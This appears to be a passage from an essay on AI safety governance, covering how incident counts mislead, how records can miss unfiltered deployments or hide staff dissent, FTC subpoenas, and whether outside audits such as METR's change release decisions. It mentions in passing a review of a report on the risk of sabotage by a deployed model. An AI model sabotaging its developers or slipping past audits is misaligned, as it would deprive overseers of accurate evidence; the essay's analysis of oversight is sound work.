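Suppose two developers must report serious incidents. In one month, the first reports 40 from 800 million conversations and the second reports 10 from 50 million. The second has four times as many reported incidents per conversation, although its raw count is a quarter of the first's. If the first developer's monitoring catches 80% of incidents and the second's catches 20%, each had 50 incidents, and the second's true rate is 16 times as high.

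A regulator that published only the counts would reward developers that have fewer users and weaker monitoring. Lin and colleagues add that developers should plan what to collect before deployment. The number of conversations, for example, may be impossible to reconstruct later if nobody logs it from the start. They use driverless cars as a case study for their argument, but they did not test whether better records lead to better conclusions. They also stress that compliance data remain useful for spotting incidents and fixing faults.

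A record can also fail to match the system. Anthropic first deployed models with filters designed to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the company ran 133 million contractor chats without those filters over the next eleven months. An auditor who read only a description of the safeguards could easily have missed this. To find it, the auditor would have needed to check logs from each service that used the models or send a test message through each one.

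Records written to satisfy a checklist can hide disagreement, because a hurried team can write "none" in the box for dissent every time. An auditor can compare the forms with what staff say in interviews, and should be suspicious if a hundred difficult releases produced no objections. Employees also need a way to report problems that never reached the form. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy that gives staff more channels for reporting breaches of its safety rules and lets them ask informally about possible breaches.

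### Records as evidence against the company

A frank record is useful to auditors and to anyone who wants to sue or investigate the company. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

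Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full findings. Elected officials could then see the redacted evidence and, if they kept it confidential, rival companies would not see it.

Staff may stop writing down what they think. If a tester writes "we should not ship this", the warning is useful to the head of safety, but an opposing lawyer could also use it as evidence against the company. The company's lawyers may then advise testers to raise concerns by phone. The record would look tidier to an auditor but contain less information, and the company's own reviewers would lose that information too.

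We don't know how often this happens at AI companies. Anthropic's August report is an encouraging sign that companies can stay candid despite some legal risk. Mowshowitz writes in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. However, Anthropic's report came out before news of the subpoenas, so later reports will be a better test.

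Lawmakers could protect written objections from use in lawsuits while leaving test results and approvals open to investigators. That would encourage testers to speak plainly, but it would also help an executive who ignored repeated, clear warnings. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by protecting only the person who wrote the objection from penalties, and not the company that received it, though this would do less to reassure the company's lawyers.

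### Whether audits change decisions

There is little evidence that these reviews change release decisions. So far, METR's reviews have most clearly affected documents. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic was revising that report too. These corrections make the public record more accurate, but the model was already in use.

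A stronger example may be Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research. Five days earlier, METR had suggested that the company's July models might already have crossed that threshold. METR had been working on its assessment since August, so the assessment may have prompted the announcement. But Anthropic cited its expectations of future models, and it might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

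Audits may also work by deterrence. A team that expects an outsider to ask about missing results is more likely to obtain them before the release, though nobody outside would see this effect. Anthropic's staff had been through several METR reviews by August, yet the public version of that month's report still gave a less informative figure than the private one, so any deterrent effect was incomplete.

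Developers could make the effect of audits on their decisions much easier to measure. Before an audit starts, a developer could record what it plans to do with the candidate model and leave the sealed record with a third party. Once the developer decides whether to release, hold or change the model, anyone could compare that decision with the original plan. After a few dozen audits, these comparisons would show how often audits change a decision, though not how often they improve it.
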